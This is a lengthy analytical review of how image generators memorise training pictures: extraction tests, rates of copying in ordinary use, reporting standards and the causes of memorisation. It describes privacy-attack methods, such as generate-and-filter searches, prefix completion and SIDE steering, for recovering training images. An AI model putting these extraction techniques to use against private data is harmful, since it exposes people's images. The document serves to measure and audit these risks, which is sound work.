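An extraction test is meant to find out whether anyone can get a particular training image out of a model, however odd the prompt and however many attempts it takes. This worst case is separate from how often ordinary users receive copies. A patient's privacy is at risk if a model returns their scan for even one strange prompt that hardly anyone would type.

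Developers need to know how much a model can be made to reproduce before they release one trained on private pictures. When Carlini and colleagues ran their tests, companies were already advertising diffusion models as a way to protect private data. Extraction tests also matter to lawyers. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts will find a copy of a work inside a language model only if the work is straightforward to extract. If courts apply the same reasoning to image generators, how much effort an extraction took will matter as much as whether it succeeded.

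### What the tester knows

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two levels of access. A black-box tester can enter any prompt and collect the pictures, but can't control the random noise or look inside the model. A white-box tester has the model itself and can also choose the noise and have the network denoise any picture.

The researchers assume that both testers know the captions of some training images. An outsider often wouldn't know them, but the assumption suits a worst-case test. It may also be realistic for medical images, whose captions can follow a standard, easily guessed format. The researchers say their main aim was to show that diffusion models can memorise individual images, not to design the most practical attack.

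### The search through Stable Diffusion 1.4

Their method, called generate-and-filter, looks for captions that give nearly the same picture with many different seeds. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the search had five steps:

1. Use CLIP descriptors to find training images with many near-duplicates, and take the captions of 350,000 of them.
2. Generate 500 pictures from each caption. The researchers used fewer, larger denoising steps than usual, which lowered the quality but made generation about ten times faster.
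3. Link every two pictures from the same caption that are nearly identical by the tiled distance.
4. Flag the caption if at least 10 of its pictures are all linked to one another.
5. Rank the flagged groups by how close their pictures are, then check them against the training images.

The filter in steps 3 and 4 doesn't use the training images, so a black-box tester could run it. But the researchers needed the training set to choose the captions in step 1, and an outsider without it would have to find promising prompts another way.

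Requiring a group of 10 pictures in which all 45 pairs match guards against coincidence. The 500 pictures from one caption form 124,750 pairs, and the whole search covers about 44 billion, so even very rare accidental likenesses would produce many false links. Carlini and colleagues adjusted the group size by hand until the number of false positives was acceptable.

The same requirement makes the search miss images that the model reproduces only occasionally. If a memorised image appears in 4% of a caption's generations, 500 generations will almost always include the 10 copies needed. The chance of getting at least 10 copies falls to a little over half at 2%, and to about 3% at 1%.

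This search found 94 matches by pixel distance and 107 near-copies in all. A tester with only the captions couldn't have compared the results with the training images, so they would have had to rely on the ranking. The ranking could pick out 50 images without a false positive, which is the best guide to how many copies an outsider could confidently claim. The total of 107 is a better minimum for how many images the model had memorised.

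### Did Imagen memorise more?

Carlini and colleagues ran the same kind of search on Google's Imagen, using the captions of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images. They generated 500 pictures for each caption and identified 23 of the training images as memorised, or 2.3%. The Stable Diffusion search found 107 memorised images from 350,000 captions, or about 0.03%, a rate 75 times lower. They conclude that memorisation depends heavily on a model's size and training.

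The extraction rates for Stable Diffusion and Imagen aren't directly comparable, because the 350,000 captions used for Stable Diffusion reach much further down the ranking of duplicated images than the 1,000 used for Imagen. Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates. At the extreme, if all 107 came from its 1,000 most-duplicated captions, its rate on those captions would be 10.7%, well above Imagen's. A fairer comparison would use the top 1,000 captions for both models, and ideally images with similar numbers of duplicates.

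In a second experiment, the researchers used the same method to select images for both models. For each training image, they calculated the average distance between its CLIP descriptor and those of its 1,000 nearest neighbours. Images with the largest averages are outliers, unlike almost anything else in the training set. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most extreme outliers, and those 3 had no duplicates in the training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most extreme outliers.

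At Imagen's rate of 0.6%, Stable Diffusion would have reproduced about 60 of its 10,000 outliers. However, most of those ranked lower than any of Imagen's 500. If both lists stopped at 500, Imagen would have reproduced three images and Stable Diffusion none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore suggests that Imagen memorised more, but doesn't show how much more.

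Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity (2 billion parameters, compared with 890 million), longer training and smaller dataset. Because the models differed in all of these ways, the experiment can't separate the causes. The three outliers show that a model can reproduce a picture that occurred only once in its training data, so removing duplicates can't rule out extraction.

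### When the tester supplies part of the picture

An autoregressive generator builds a picture from a sequence of tokens, so a tester can supply the beginning of a training image and see whether the model reproduces the rest. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues did this in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025), using models that were trained on ImageNet and generate images from a class label instead of a written prompt.

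The researchers first measured how well each model predicted the tokens of its training images. They kept the five best-predicted images from each of the 1,000 classes. They then gave the model the first tokens of each of these 5,000 candidates, let it generate the rest, and counted the result as memorised if its SSCD score against the original was at least 0.75.

The largest model, VAR-d30, with 2.1 billion parameters, reproduced 698 images. RAR-XXL reproduced 36 and MAR-H five, while smaller versions of the three models reproduced none. VAR-d30 and RAR-XXL reproduced five of the same images, so some images may be easier to memorise whatever the model's design.

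Kowalczuk and colleagues contrast their 5,000 generations with the 175 million that Carlini and colleagues needed to find 50 images. This exaggerates the difference in several ways:

- The 50 are only the images that the earlier search could identify without a false positive. It found 107 in all.
- The 5,000 generations don't include the work of running the training images through the model to find candidates.
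- Carlini and colleagues supplied only captions, whereas here the model received part of the answer. VAR-d30 builds its pictures from coarse to fine, so the first tokens describe a rough version of the whole image.

The head start alone doesn't explain the matches, because the method produced no copies of held-out images. The models must have learned something specific about the 698 images. But the test doesn't meet the definition of extraction that Carlini and colleagues used, since the tester must already have the training image. It is better suited to a developer auditing its own model than to showing what an outsider could obtain. The 698 images are 14% of the most promising candidates, not of the training set.

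### When the tester has no captions

*SIDE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a substitute for the prompt to extract memorised images from unconditional models, which take no prompt. Many researchers had thought these models were fairly safe from extraction because a tester has no obvious way to steer them towards a memorised image. Chen, Wang and colleagues generated a set of pictures, sorted them into clusters by their descriptors, and discarded the loosest clusters. They then trained an extra component to steer the model towards a chosen cluster and used it to generate more pictures. The method is white-box, but it doesn't need the training images until the final comparison.

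For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers generated 512,000 pictures with each method and compared them with images already known to be memorised. Without steering, no picture scored above 0.6 on SSCD. With SIDE, 0.131% did, or about 670 pictures, but these matched only around 30 different training images. A baseline method with ordinary guidance found about half as many. The experiment shows that steering works, but it can't measure how many other images the model has memorised, because the researchers searched only for known ones.

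Some of SIDE's other percentages are based on very few pictures. On ImageNet, a rate of 0.039% means one generation out of 2,560. For a model trained on 25,000 celebrity portraits, 20.5% of the generations scored between 0.4 and 0.5, which Chen, Wang and colleagues call low-similarity memorisation, but only 0.03% scored above 0.6. Portraits framed in the same way naturally resemble one another, so the 20.5% figure is poor evidence of copying without a comparison with held-out portraits.

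*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* describes a way to find images that a model may have memorised, without using captions, training images or an extra network. The tester starts with any picture, adds a large amount of noise, has the model remove it without a prompt, and repeats this up to 10,000 times. The picture usually keeps changing, but sometimes the model restores nearly the same picture for hundreds or thousands of rounds, which suggests that the model has memorised that picture.

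In one run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the picture stayed a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 rounds and later became a room with a white couch, while the art on the walls kept changing. Somepalli and colleagues had already traced both rooms to repeated training images, which is good evidence that the method found real templates. Other runs produced logos, product photographs and placeholder pictures from websites, and a reverse image search found close matches online.

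Persistence alone doesn't prove memorisation, because with little added noise the process also settles into plain colours and simple patterns. A test with prompts makes persistence easier to interpret. After the prompt “Ann Graham Lotz” had produced the memorised portrait, the researchers removed the prompt and continued. In four of five runs, the portrait remained through all 1,000 further rounds. The prompt “Abbey Road album cover” produced pictures that resembled the Beatles cover but never settled on it, and they drifted away within a few rounds after the prompt was removed. The study took less than 1,000 hours on a single graphics card. It provides examples of memorised images but doesn't count everything the model has memorised.

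### Ordinary product names

Someone can also extract a training image without trying to. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) noted that print-on-demand shops paste thousands of designs onto the same product photographs. They collected 108 product phrases from such shops, including "area rug" and "unisex T-shirt", and added simple descriptions such as "floral" or "blue". They generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one graphics card.

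To find repeated templates, they used segmentation to hide the part of each picture that a customer can change, then grouped pictures whose remaining areas had very similar CLIP descriptors. They also searched by eye because the segmentation often failed. They identified 67 templates, and 43 of the 108 phrases produced at least one. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" could produce the face of a real person who had modelled for a shop.

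Yarkoni and colleagues compare their 67 templates with the totals from earlier studies and conclude that their method finds productive prompts more accurately, but the totals count different things. Carlini and colleagues counted near-copies of individual photographs, while a template needs to match only in its fixed parts. The 170 listed for Somepalli and colleagues are generated images that scored above an SSCD threshold, and they can include several copies of one image and some false positives.

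Because much of the labelling was manual, Yarkoni and colleagues asked 70 volunteers to compare source images with pairs of generations from the same prompt. The volunteers' judgements supported the labels, which confirms that other people could see the likenesses. Their judgements don't confirm that each source file was in the training data. For many templates, the researchers found the source on a shop's website rather than in LAION.

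The study also found copies that the rule of 10 near-identical pictures would miss. Some recognisable templates appeared fewer than 10 times, and one phrase could produce several templates mixed with new pictures. Other generated pictures combined a tattoo from one photograph with the hair from another, so the whole picture matched neither closely.

### Newer and commercial generators

Yarkoni and colleagues tried the productive phrases on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux Schnell and Midjourney 6.1. All three still produced some recognisable templates, but fewer than older models did. In Midjourney, the phrase “Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt” gave almost exact copies in version 4 and close likenesses in version 6.1. These results are weak evidence that newer models have memorised less, because the researchers had chosen the phrases for their success on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a model with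 different training data may have memorised different pictures.

In a broader test of commercial systems, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), from Sony AI, examined whether 14 widely used generators, 11 of them private, would produce fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. As of March 2026, all 14 readily produced recognisable examples, and they refused requests for logos least often. The results show that the generators have learned what these subjects look like, but they don't measure how many individual training images someone could extract, because a new drawing of a famous character counts as recognisable even if it matches no training image.

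Outside testers of a closed generator usually have neither the training captions nor a reference set to search for the originals. The service may also block prompts or outputs, so a failed extraction can mean either that the model didn't memorise the picture or that the service blocked the attempt. Only the company, or a tester with inside access, can easily tell which.

### Are the counts tiny and contrived?

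The 107 images are less than one in a million of the 160 million training images that Carlini and colleagues counted. Finding them took 175 million generations, from captions that hardly any user would type. Chen, Vice and colleagues write that near-duplicates are “rare and difficult to elicit from modern models”, although the generators in their experiments were no newer than Stable Diffusion 2.1. On this view, extraction tests find highly unusual cases and reveal little about how image generators work.

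Other research supports part of this. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes "attribution decay", meaning that pictures generated by models trained on large datasets often can't be traced to particular training images. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about novelty from 2,500 ordinary generations per model. But it compared them with only 2,500 pictures by people, so it would have missed a copy of almost anything else. Its threshold also allows for about 25 false alarms per model. If one generation in 1,000 were a copy, the sample would contain only two or three copies, too few to stand out among the false alarms.

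The main reply is that extraction counts are lower bounds. Lemley and Cooper, writing about language models, point out that a valid extraction can produce only what a model has memorised, but a tester can't necessarily extract everything it has memorised. There are three reasons to expect that Stable Diffusion has memorised more than 107 images. The search covered the captions of about 0.2% of the training images, usually missed images that appeared in fewer than 2% of a caption's generations, and looked only for copies of whole pictures.

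The last restriction may exclude most of the copying. Majhi and Bagchi examined 1,826 prompts known to bring out memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only 39 generations, or 2.1%, were pixel-level copies, and they came from five of the 61 source images. Most of the memorisation was of layout. A pixel threshold can therefore miss most of the memorisation, although a critic could also cite the 2.1% as evidence that exact copying is rare even with the most favourable prompts.

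The total also depends on how long the tester keeps going. If training image i appears with probability pᵢ in each generation, then N generations will produce, on average, this many different training images:

expected number = Σ(1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ)

A model that yields few different memorised images per generation may still have memorised many. Suppose a model has memorised 100 images that each appear once in 1,000 generations, and 10,000 more that each appear once in 10 million. A tester would find about 110 of them on average with 10,000 generations, and about 1,050 with a million. The yield of different images per generation falls from 1.1% to 0.1%, although the tester has found almost ten times as many. Chen, Wang and colleagues generated a million portraits to check the formula, and their counts followed it closely.

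However, a lower bound doesn't show how large the true number is. The rate from the 350,000 captions can't be applied to all 160 million training images, because the researchers chose captions whose images were unusually likely to be memorised. The rate for the rest is probably much lower, so the resulting estimate of about 49,000 memorised images is probably much too high. The bound also holds only if the matches are real, which is well supported for the 94 images that passed both the pixel threshold and a visual check, but much less so for portraits in SIDE's low-similarity range.

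The objection that these tests are contrived applies to the autoregressive test, in which the model received part of each picture, but hardly to a request for a floral area rug. Yarkoni and colleagues also tried 35 prompts that real users had typed, choosing the shortest ones that contained the team's product phrases, and 15 of them produced template copies. Because of that selection, 15 in 35 isn't a rate for ordinary use, but the wording was not artificial.

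An artificial prompt can prove that a model has memorised a picture, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the picture's content. Such a test shows that the model can reproduce the images found, although the number of images extracted doesn't measure how often people receive copies.

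## How often ordinary use produces copies

Extraction tests use the prompts most likely to bring out a copy. A separate question is what share of the pictures that people ordinarily receive are copies. This typical-use rate is an average over everything people ask for:

typical-use rate = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of requests that use prompt i, and cᵢ is the probability that a picture generated from that prompt is a copy. Suppose model A has memorised 100 photographs but reproduces them only from captions that nobody types. Model B has memorised one sofa, which it draws in 20% of the pictures it generates from a phrase that occurs in one request in 200. An extraction test could find 100 images in model A and only one in model B, but the typical-use rate is zero for A and 0.1% for B.

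Only the companies that run the generators can see what people ask for, so outside evaluators have to use a public collection of prompts. Their choice of prompts, reference set or similarity threshold can considerably change the rate of copying they measure.

### Two rates for Stable Diffusion

Somepalli and colleagues randomly selected 9,000 images from a LAION subset of 12 million images chosen for visual appeal. They used the captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared each generated image with all 12 million using SSCD, a copy-detection descriptor. About 170 generated images had similarity scores above 0.5.

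In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, the same researchers then tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on prompts from real users. They drew 100,000 at random from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts written for Stable Diffusion.

| | LAION captions | User prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| Generations | 9,000 | 100,000 |
| Images searched | 12 million | About 400 million |
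| Share of training data searched | Under 0.6% | Roughly 40% |
| Generations above 0.5 | About 170 (1.88%) | About 1,200 (1.2%) |
| Generations confirmed as copies | Not reported | Not reported |

Both samples are large enough that sampling error is small. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.6% to 2.2% for the LAION captions and 1.1% to 1.3% for the user prompts. The greater uncertainty is how many of the flagged pictures are copies.

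Some clearly are not. Besides plain textures, the follow-up study shows false matches between pictures in a similar style and a few between animated images. The researchers suggest that SSCD may have trouble with such pictures because its developers trained it mostly on real images. They do not say how many of the 1,200 matches are false, so 1.2% is the rate of candidates for copying. To turn it into a copying rate, an evaluator needs the precision and recall of the search:

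copying rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

If 70% of the flagged pictures were copies and the search found 60% of all copies, the copying rate would be 1.2% × 0.7 / 0.6, or 1.4%. If only 30% of the flagged pictures were copies, the rate would be 0.6%. The researchers describe both published rates as underestimates, because they searched only part of the training data and SSCD misses some copies. But the rates are underestimates only if the missed copies outnumber the false matches, and neither study measured this.

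The flagged pictures show that users can receive a likeness they did not ask for. One user asked for a flower made of fire on a black background and got an image that matched a picture of orchids in LAION. In other cases, the prompt described the matching picture precisely, for example by naming the actor Jake Gyllenhaal.

### How the choice of prompts changes the rate

Captions from the training data can contain phrases that the model associates with particular pictures, so Somepalli and colleagues warn that their sample of these captions may overstate copying. They knew of no way to draw "typical" captions for comparison. Experienced users also add phrases that are common in LAION, such as "35mm" or an artist's name, so real prompts can have the same effect.

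The fall from 1.88% to 1.2% does not measure the effect of the prompts, because the follow-up also used a different model and a reference set more than 30 times as large. The model's developers had removed at least some duplicates from its training data, which would tend to lower the rate, while the larger reference set would tend to raise it. To isolate the effect of the prompts, an evaluator would have to run both sets of prompts through the same model and search the same reference images.

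Even real prompts represent only the people who wrote them. DiffusionDB contains prompts from early users of Stable Diffusion, who may have wanted different kinds of pictures than people who ask a chatbot to illustrate a school worksheet today.

Prompt collections differ in how often they contain the same phrases. Yarkoni and colleagues searched two collections for the 108 product phrases, such as "area rug", that they had tested for template copies. The phrases appeared in 818 of 1.8 million DiffusionDB prompts (0.05%) and in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts (0.18%). Even if all those prompts produced a copy every time, they would add at most 0.05 percentage points to the typical-use rate for DiffusionDB and 0.18 for Midjourney. Other prompts must account for nearly all of the 1.2% in the follow-up study.

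The 12,706 Midjourney prompts include only 3,883 distinct prompts. An evaluator who samples from the distinct prompts gives a popular request the same weight as one typed once. Measuring how often typical use produces copies requires sampling from all requests, including repeats. Yarkoni and colleagues could not calculate this rate because they did not have the images users originally received.

### How the reference set changes the rate

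A larger reference set can reveal more copies. Somepalli and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate a version of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, but their search found no match for it. The 12 million images they searched did not include the painting, though the 600 million used in a later stage of training did.

The developers used the 12 million searched pictures in the final rounds of training, and the prompts came from the same subset, so the pictures are not a random sample of the training data. Dividing the rate by the share of the data searched therefore would not correct for the unsearched data. For the LAION captions, 1.88% divided by 0.6% is more than 300%, which is impossible.

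A larger reference set also gives every generation more chances to match by accident:

expected false matches per generation = number of reference images × false-match rate per pair

Suppose a measure wrongly matches one in every 100 million pairs of unrelated pictures. With 12 million reference images, the expected number of false matches per generation is 0.12. With 400 million it is 4, and with 2 billion it is 20. If the errors were spread evenly, a search of the full training set would flag almost every generation. The evaluator would have to raise the threshold, which would exclude more of the cropped or partly altered copies.

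SSCD must do much better than this at a threshold of 0.5, since only 1.2% of the generations in the follow-up had a match. But the study compared about 40 trillion pairs, so one false match in every 33 billion would be enough to produce all 1,200 flagged generations, if each had one. Even if the error rate per pair is very low, researchers still need to look at the matches.

In practice, some images produce far more false matches than others. A plain gradient may match thousands of reference images, while a detailed street scene matches none. The expected number of false matches per generation therefore doesn't reliably show what share of generations have at least one. An evaluator can measure that share directly by searching the same reference set for matches to new photographs that cannot have come from it.

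### Why extraction counts are not rates of use

From 350,000 captions, Carlini and colleagues report a total of 109 memorised images, or about 0.03%. (The 94 and 13 images that they count separately add up to 107.) The rate of 1.88% for random LAION captions is some 60 times higher, although Carlini and colleagues had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. The figures seem to contradict each other only because they measure different things:

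- **Unit.** The 109 are different training images, while the 170 are generations, several of which may copy the same image.
- **Type of match.** Carlini and colleagues looked for near-copies of whole pictures. An SSCD score above 0.5 can also come from a shared background or object.
- **Repetition.** The extraction search flagged a caption only if at least 10 of its 500 generations were nearly identical. The sample of ordinary captions could count a copy that appeared once.
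- **Checking.** People confirmed the 109 near-copies, but nobody has published a confirmed count for the 170.

An evaluator cannot convert the result of an extraction test into the rate of copying in typical use, or the reverse. To estimate the typical-use rate from an extraction test, the evaluator would need to know how often people use each prompt that produced a copy and how often that prompt does so. The estimate would still miss copies from prompts the test did not try.

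### What it means to find no copies

If the true copying rate is r, the probability of seeing no copies in n independent generations is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on r at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n. An evaluator who finds no copies in 3,000 generations can therefore rule out rates above about 0.1%. OpenAI reports that its tools make 4 billion pictures a week, so a rate of 0.1% would mean 4 million copies a week. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about 3 million generations without a copy.

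The calculation assumes that the search detects every copy. If it detects only 60%, the limit for 3,000 generations rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. The limit does not cover copies of pictures outside the reference set.

It also assumes that each generation comes from a newly drawn prompt. If the evaluator made 100 pictures from each of 30 prompts, they would learn a lot about those prompts but little about others. Even if none of the 30 produced a copy, as many as 9.5% of all prompts could still do so.

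### Testing generators with secret training data

When the training data is secret, the evaluator has to find another reference set, for example by searching the web. Yarkoni and colleagues traced many of their templates by using Google Lens, which finds web pictures that resemble a given one, and by looking through shops' websites. Starting from suspicious pictures made by DeepFloyd IF, they found templates they had not seen in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Midjourney had no public programming interface, so they could try only a limited set of prompts, and they collected the four pictures it returned for each.

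A web search can find a convincing source, but it is a poor way to estimate how often a generator copies. The evaluator does not know how many pictures the search engine compared or how it ranked them, and the original may have disappeared from the web. The supposed source may also be a generated picture that someone posted later. When Hoag and colleagues collected real images from the web for a different test, they searched only for material from before 2022 to reduce the risk of including generated pictures. An evaluator looking for sources could do the same, but would then miss more recent originals.

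Owners can also compare generations with their own catalogues. A photo agency has a complete reference set for testing whether a generator copies its pictures, and it has captions to use as prompts. Searching a catalogue of one million pictures also gives far fewer chances for accidental matches than searching billions. However, the result applies only to that catalogue, and prompts taken from the agency's captions would again overrepresent requests for pictures like its own.

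The newest pictures in the agency's catalogue can serve as a control. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) gives January 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so pictures that the agency first published after that date should not have been in the training data. If they match generated images as often as the older pictures do, the matches are probably coincidences.

This control works only if the generator cannot look things up. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), thinking mode can bring in live results from the web. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) reports results with and without image search, and notes that the model occasionally pastes parts of the user's picture into the result when editing. A copy from a web search or an uploaded picture counts towards the rate of copies users receive. But it is not evidence of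 memorisation, so the evaluator should count it separately or switch search off.

Closed services can also change or refuse a prompt. Hoag and colleagues note that OpenAI lists "Prompt Transformations" among its safety measures for DALL·E 3, so the model may receive different words from those the evaluator typed. In their test of characters, celebrities and logos, Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about half the prompts, while Stability AI's models refused about 1%. If a service refuses 500 of 1,000 requests and five of the 500 pictures it returns are copies, the copying rate can correctly be given as 0.5% per request or 1% per picture.

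Developers can avoid most of these problems because they have the training data and a record of users' prompts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes one internal check. After removing duplicates and retraining, OpenAI prompted the new model with 50,000 captions from the training data, and it never reproduced the image that belonged to the caption. By the calculation above, this puts the rate of such copies below about 0.006% for captions of that kind, if the check recognised every copy.

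OpenAI also searched the entire training set for the nearest match to each of the 50,000 generations, to catch copies of other images. This wider search was important because, in the study by Somepalli and colleagues, none of the 9,000 generations matched the image that its caption came from. Checking only those pairs would have missed all of the roughly 170 matches, which were with other images.

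### What benchmarks and developers report

General benchmarks for image generators seldom measure how often ordinary use produces copies, even when they include a score for originality. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) compares 26 generators on a benchmark called HEIM. It defines originality as generating novel images and avoiding copyright infringement. A detector looks for watermarks, and at least five crowd workers rate how original each picture is, given its description, on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither method compares the picture with any reference image.

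An exact copy of a photograph without a watermark would therefore pass the detector and seem original to raters who had never seen the source. The two measures can also give very different results. The generator GigaGAN did best on the watermark measure, almost never producing one, but won only 24% of its comparisons with other systems on human-rated originality. One version of Openjourney had the highest human rating, winning 86%, although Webster found more than 100 copies from an Openjourney model. Lexica Search, which Lee and colleagues list as combining diffusion with retrieval, scored the same as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

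Lee and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions from the originality ratings alone, because such judgements are subjective and artists or lawyers might disagree with the public. The ratings record which pictures people find original, but a model with a high score may still copy often.

The benchmark by Hoag and colleagues measures recognisable characters, celebrities and logos instead. For most of the 14 generators, 30% to 45% of the prompts produced a picture that the automated judge classed as recognisable. Even prompts that described the subject without naming it did so 27% to 28% of the time on average. These figures are much higher than 1.2% because every prompt was about one of 201 chosen subjects, and because a new drawing of Wonder Woman counts. The judge was also unreliable, as it classified only 67.7% of the pictures in a validation set correctly, and answering "no" every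 time would have been correct for 54%.

Recent documentation from OpenAI and Google DeepMind gives no copying rate. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* report tests for sexual content, violence, hate and other policy violations. Google DeepMind's model cards for Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image report human ratings of quality and describe safety reviews. None of the four documents reports comparing generated images with training images, though the companies may have done so internally.

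A company could publish how often its image generator copies without revealing the training data. For Images 2.0, OpenAI already reports how many pictures it generated, how many broke its rules and how many of those its filters caught. It could report copying the same way. OpenAI warns that its safety figures come from deliberately difficult prompts and are "not representative of how often such prompts arise in production traffic". A copying test would need the same warning, or a second sample drawn from ordinary requests.

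The two large samples with published rates so far come from 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion. They are reasonable evidence that about one or two of every hundred images generated under those conditions resembled training images, but they cannot establish the rate for the systems most people use now.

### What a copying rate must report

To make a copying rate interpretable, an evaluator should state:

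1. The system, its version, the test date and the settings, including whether it could search the web or use uploaded pictures.
2. The source of the prompts, how the evaluator sampled them, and whether repeated requests count more than once.
3. The number of prompts, the number of generations for each, and how many requests the service refused.
4. The size and origin of the reference set, and what share of the training data it covers, if anyone knows.
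5. The definition of a copy, the similarity measure and the threshold, with the rate at one stricter and one looser threshold.
6. How many flagged pictures people checked, how they chose them, and how many were copies.
7. How many known copies the search finds, including cropped, mirrored and partial ones.
8. How often new pictures that cannot be copies match the same reference set.
9. The unit of the count (generations, prompts or different source images) and the denominator.
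10. A confidence interval, or an upper limit if the test found no copies.

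## Why some images are memorised and what signs this leaves in the model

Carlini and colleagues used the captions of 350,000 heavily repeated images as prompts, and only about 0.03% of them produced a near-copy. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, but this result suggests that it isn't enough on its own. Memorisation also depends on the captions, the length of training, the size of the model and the other images in the training set.

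### Repeated images and repeated captions

A picture can appear many times on the web with the same caption or with a different one each time. To separate the two cases, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* searched 8 million LAION entries for near-identical images. It found about 50 clusters of at least 250 images, took 40 captions from each and gave them to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model closely reproduced the images of some clusters, but only where the captions were also alike. Webster started from images that came out as exact copies and found that they had repeated captions more often than other heavily repeated images did.

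The researchers then tested this by training Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on 10,000 LAION images, sampling some images five times as often as others. They measured copying with the replication score, which is based on the most similar 5% of generations. The score was 0.638 without repetition and 0.663 when each repeated image kept the same caption. When the repeated images had varied captions, it was 0.576, lower than with no repetition.

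The training objective favours memorisation when a caption always comes with the same picture. If the picture comes with 20 different captions, each pairing appears less often in training, and the captions probably share more wording with those of other images.

### Distinctive captions and simple pictures

In another experiment, the same team trained models on photographs from ten ImageNet classes and changed only the captions. Copying was lowest when every photograph had the caption "An image" and highest when a captioning program had described each photograph individually. Captions made of six random tokens were just as distinctive as the descriptions but led to less copying, so a distinctive caption seems to lead to more copying if it also fits the picture. Varying the captions across a dataset therefore encourages memorisation, although giving the same image many captions discourages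 it.

The team also found that pictures with little detail tended to have higher similarity scores, with correlations of about −0.3 between score and complexity. They conclude that models are more likely to memorise simple images. However, they measured similarity with SSCD, which can give high scores to plain pictures that are not copies, so part of the correlation may come from the measure.

### Training length, dataset size and model size

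A model has more chances to learn each image when it trains for longer or on a smaller dataset. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained six models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet pictures. After about a million training steps, every model except the one trained on 4,096 pictures produced only copies. The researchers counted a generated image as a copy if it was much closer to its nearest training image than to the second nearest.

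The models' prediction error on held-out pictures kept falling all this time, so a developer who watched only that error would have seen no sign of memorisation. In the synthetic experiments of Buchanan and colleagues, by contrast, copying and failure on held-out data began together. Sule and colleagues suggest watching the curvature of the error, which measures how sharply the error bends as the picture changes. On held-out pictures, the curvature first fell and then rose once a model was memorising heavily. A developer could use the curvature to decide when to stop training, but it didn't predict how often a model would reproduce a particular image.

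The effect of model size is harder to isolate because Imagen and Stable Diffusion differed in more than size. The autoregressive models that Kowalczuk and colleagues tested allow a cleaner comparison. Only the largest version of each design reproduced any training images.

### What the other images do

Repeating one image in a dataset of fixed size leaves less room for others, so repetition and lack of variety are easy to confuse. In September 2026, Yin and colleagues separated them by training 75 flow-matching models on small CIFAR-10 images. They varied how often a target image occurred, from once to 16 times, and how many different images of the same class appeared with it, from 25 to 400, while keeping the total number of training entries the same.

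With four repetitions and 25 other images of the class, the models reproduced all 30 targets at least once. With 400 other images, they reproduced two of the 30 (6.7%).

A separate experiment with 15 models tested whether the number of entries or their variety mattered:

| Other images of the same class | Entries | Targets reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 25 images, once each | 25 | 86.0% |
| 25 images, 16 times each | 400 | 80.7% |
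| 400 images, once each | 400 | 18.0% |

Adding repeated entries made little difference, but replacing them with different images lowered the rate by more than 60 percentage points. Some of this gap arose because the models with 400 different images had learned less by then. Only 56.6% of their generations showed a recognisable example of the requested class. After twice as much training, 80.0% did, but the models still reproduced only 30.0% of the targets, compared with 78.0% for the models with repeated entries.

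Varied training images seem to reduce copying by overwriting what the model has learned about the target. Yin and colleagues trained models in pairs, with and without the targets, to measure what the targets contributed. After the targets were removed from training, models whose other images were varied kept 14% of their initial advantage on the targets, compared with 35% for models whose other images were repetitive. Transferring the overwriting effect of the varied images to a model trained on repetitive ones also reduced copying, which is good evidence that overwriting is a cause of the reduction.

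These models generated 32 by 32 pixel images from class labels, so the percentages don't carry over to text-to-image generators. If the effect itself carries over, a picture repeated four times in a narrow catalogue would be at greater risk of being memorised than one repeated four times among thousands of varied pictures of the same kind, so counting duplicates would not be enough to assess the risk.

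### How a prompt sets off recall

A memorised image comes out only if something in the generation process leads to it. Kim and colleagues follow this process through the two predictions that guidance combines, one made with the prompt and one without. At the first denoising step, the input is pure noise, so the prediction without the prompt is close to the average of all training images. With a memorised prompt, the other prediction can already be the training image. The guidance formula then gives

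guided prediction ≈ average + λ × (training image − average)

If a value is 0.5 in the average and 0.6 in the training image, a λ of 7.5 turns it into 1.25. The first step therefore overshoots the training image in the direction away from the average. Both predictions at the next step use this result as input, so even the one made without the prompt begins to move towards the training image. If both have reached it by the last step, the finished picture is a copy.

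Kim and colleagues also show how well the model must have learned the pair. They assume that the network makes the best possible predictions. The chance that the first prediction made with the prompt falls within distance r of the training image is then at least about

1 − ((1 − a) / a) × e / r²

where e is the expected squared error for that image and caption at the highest noise level, and a is the quantity from the noise formula, close to zero at this level. With a at 0.005, a 90% guarantee requires e to be below about 0.0005 × r². This is a sufficient condition, so a model may also recall images that it has learned less precisely.

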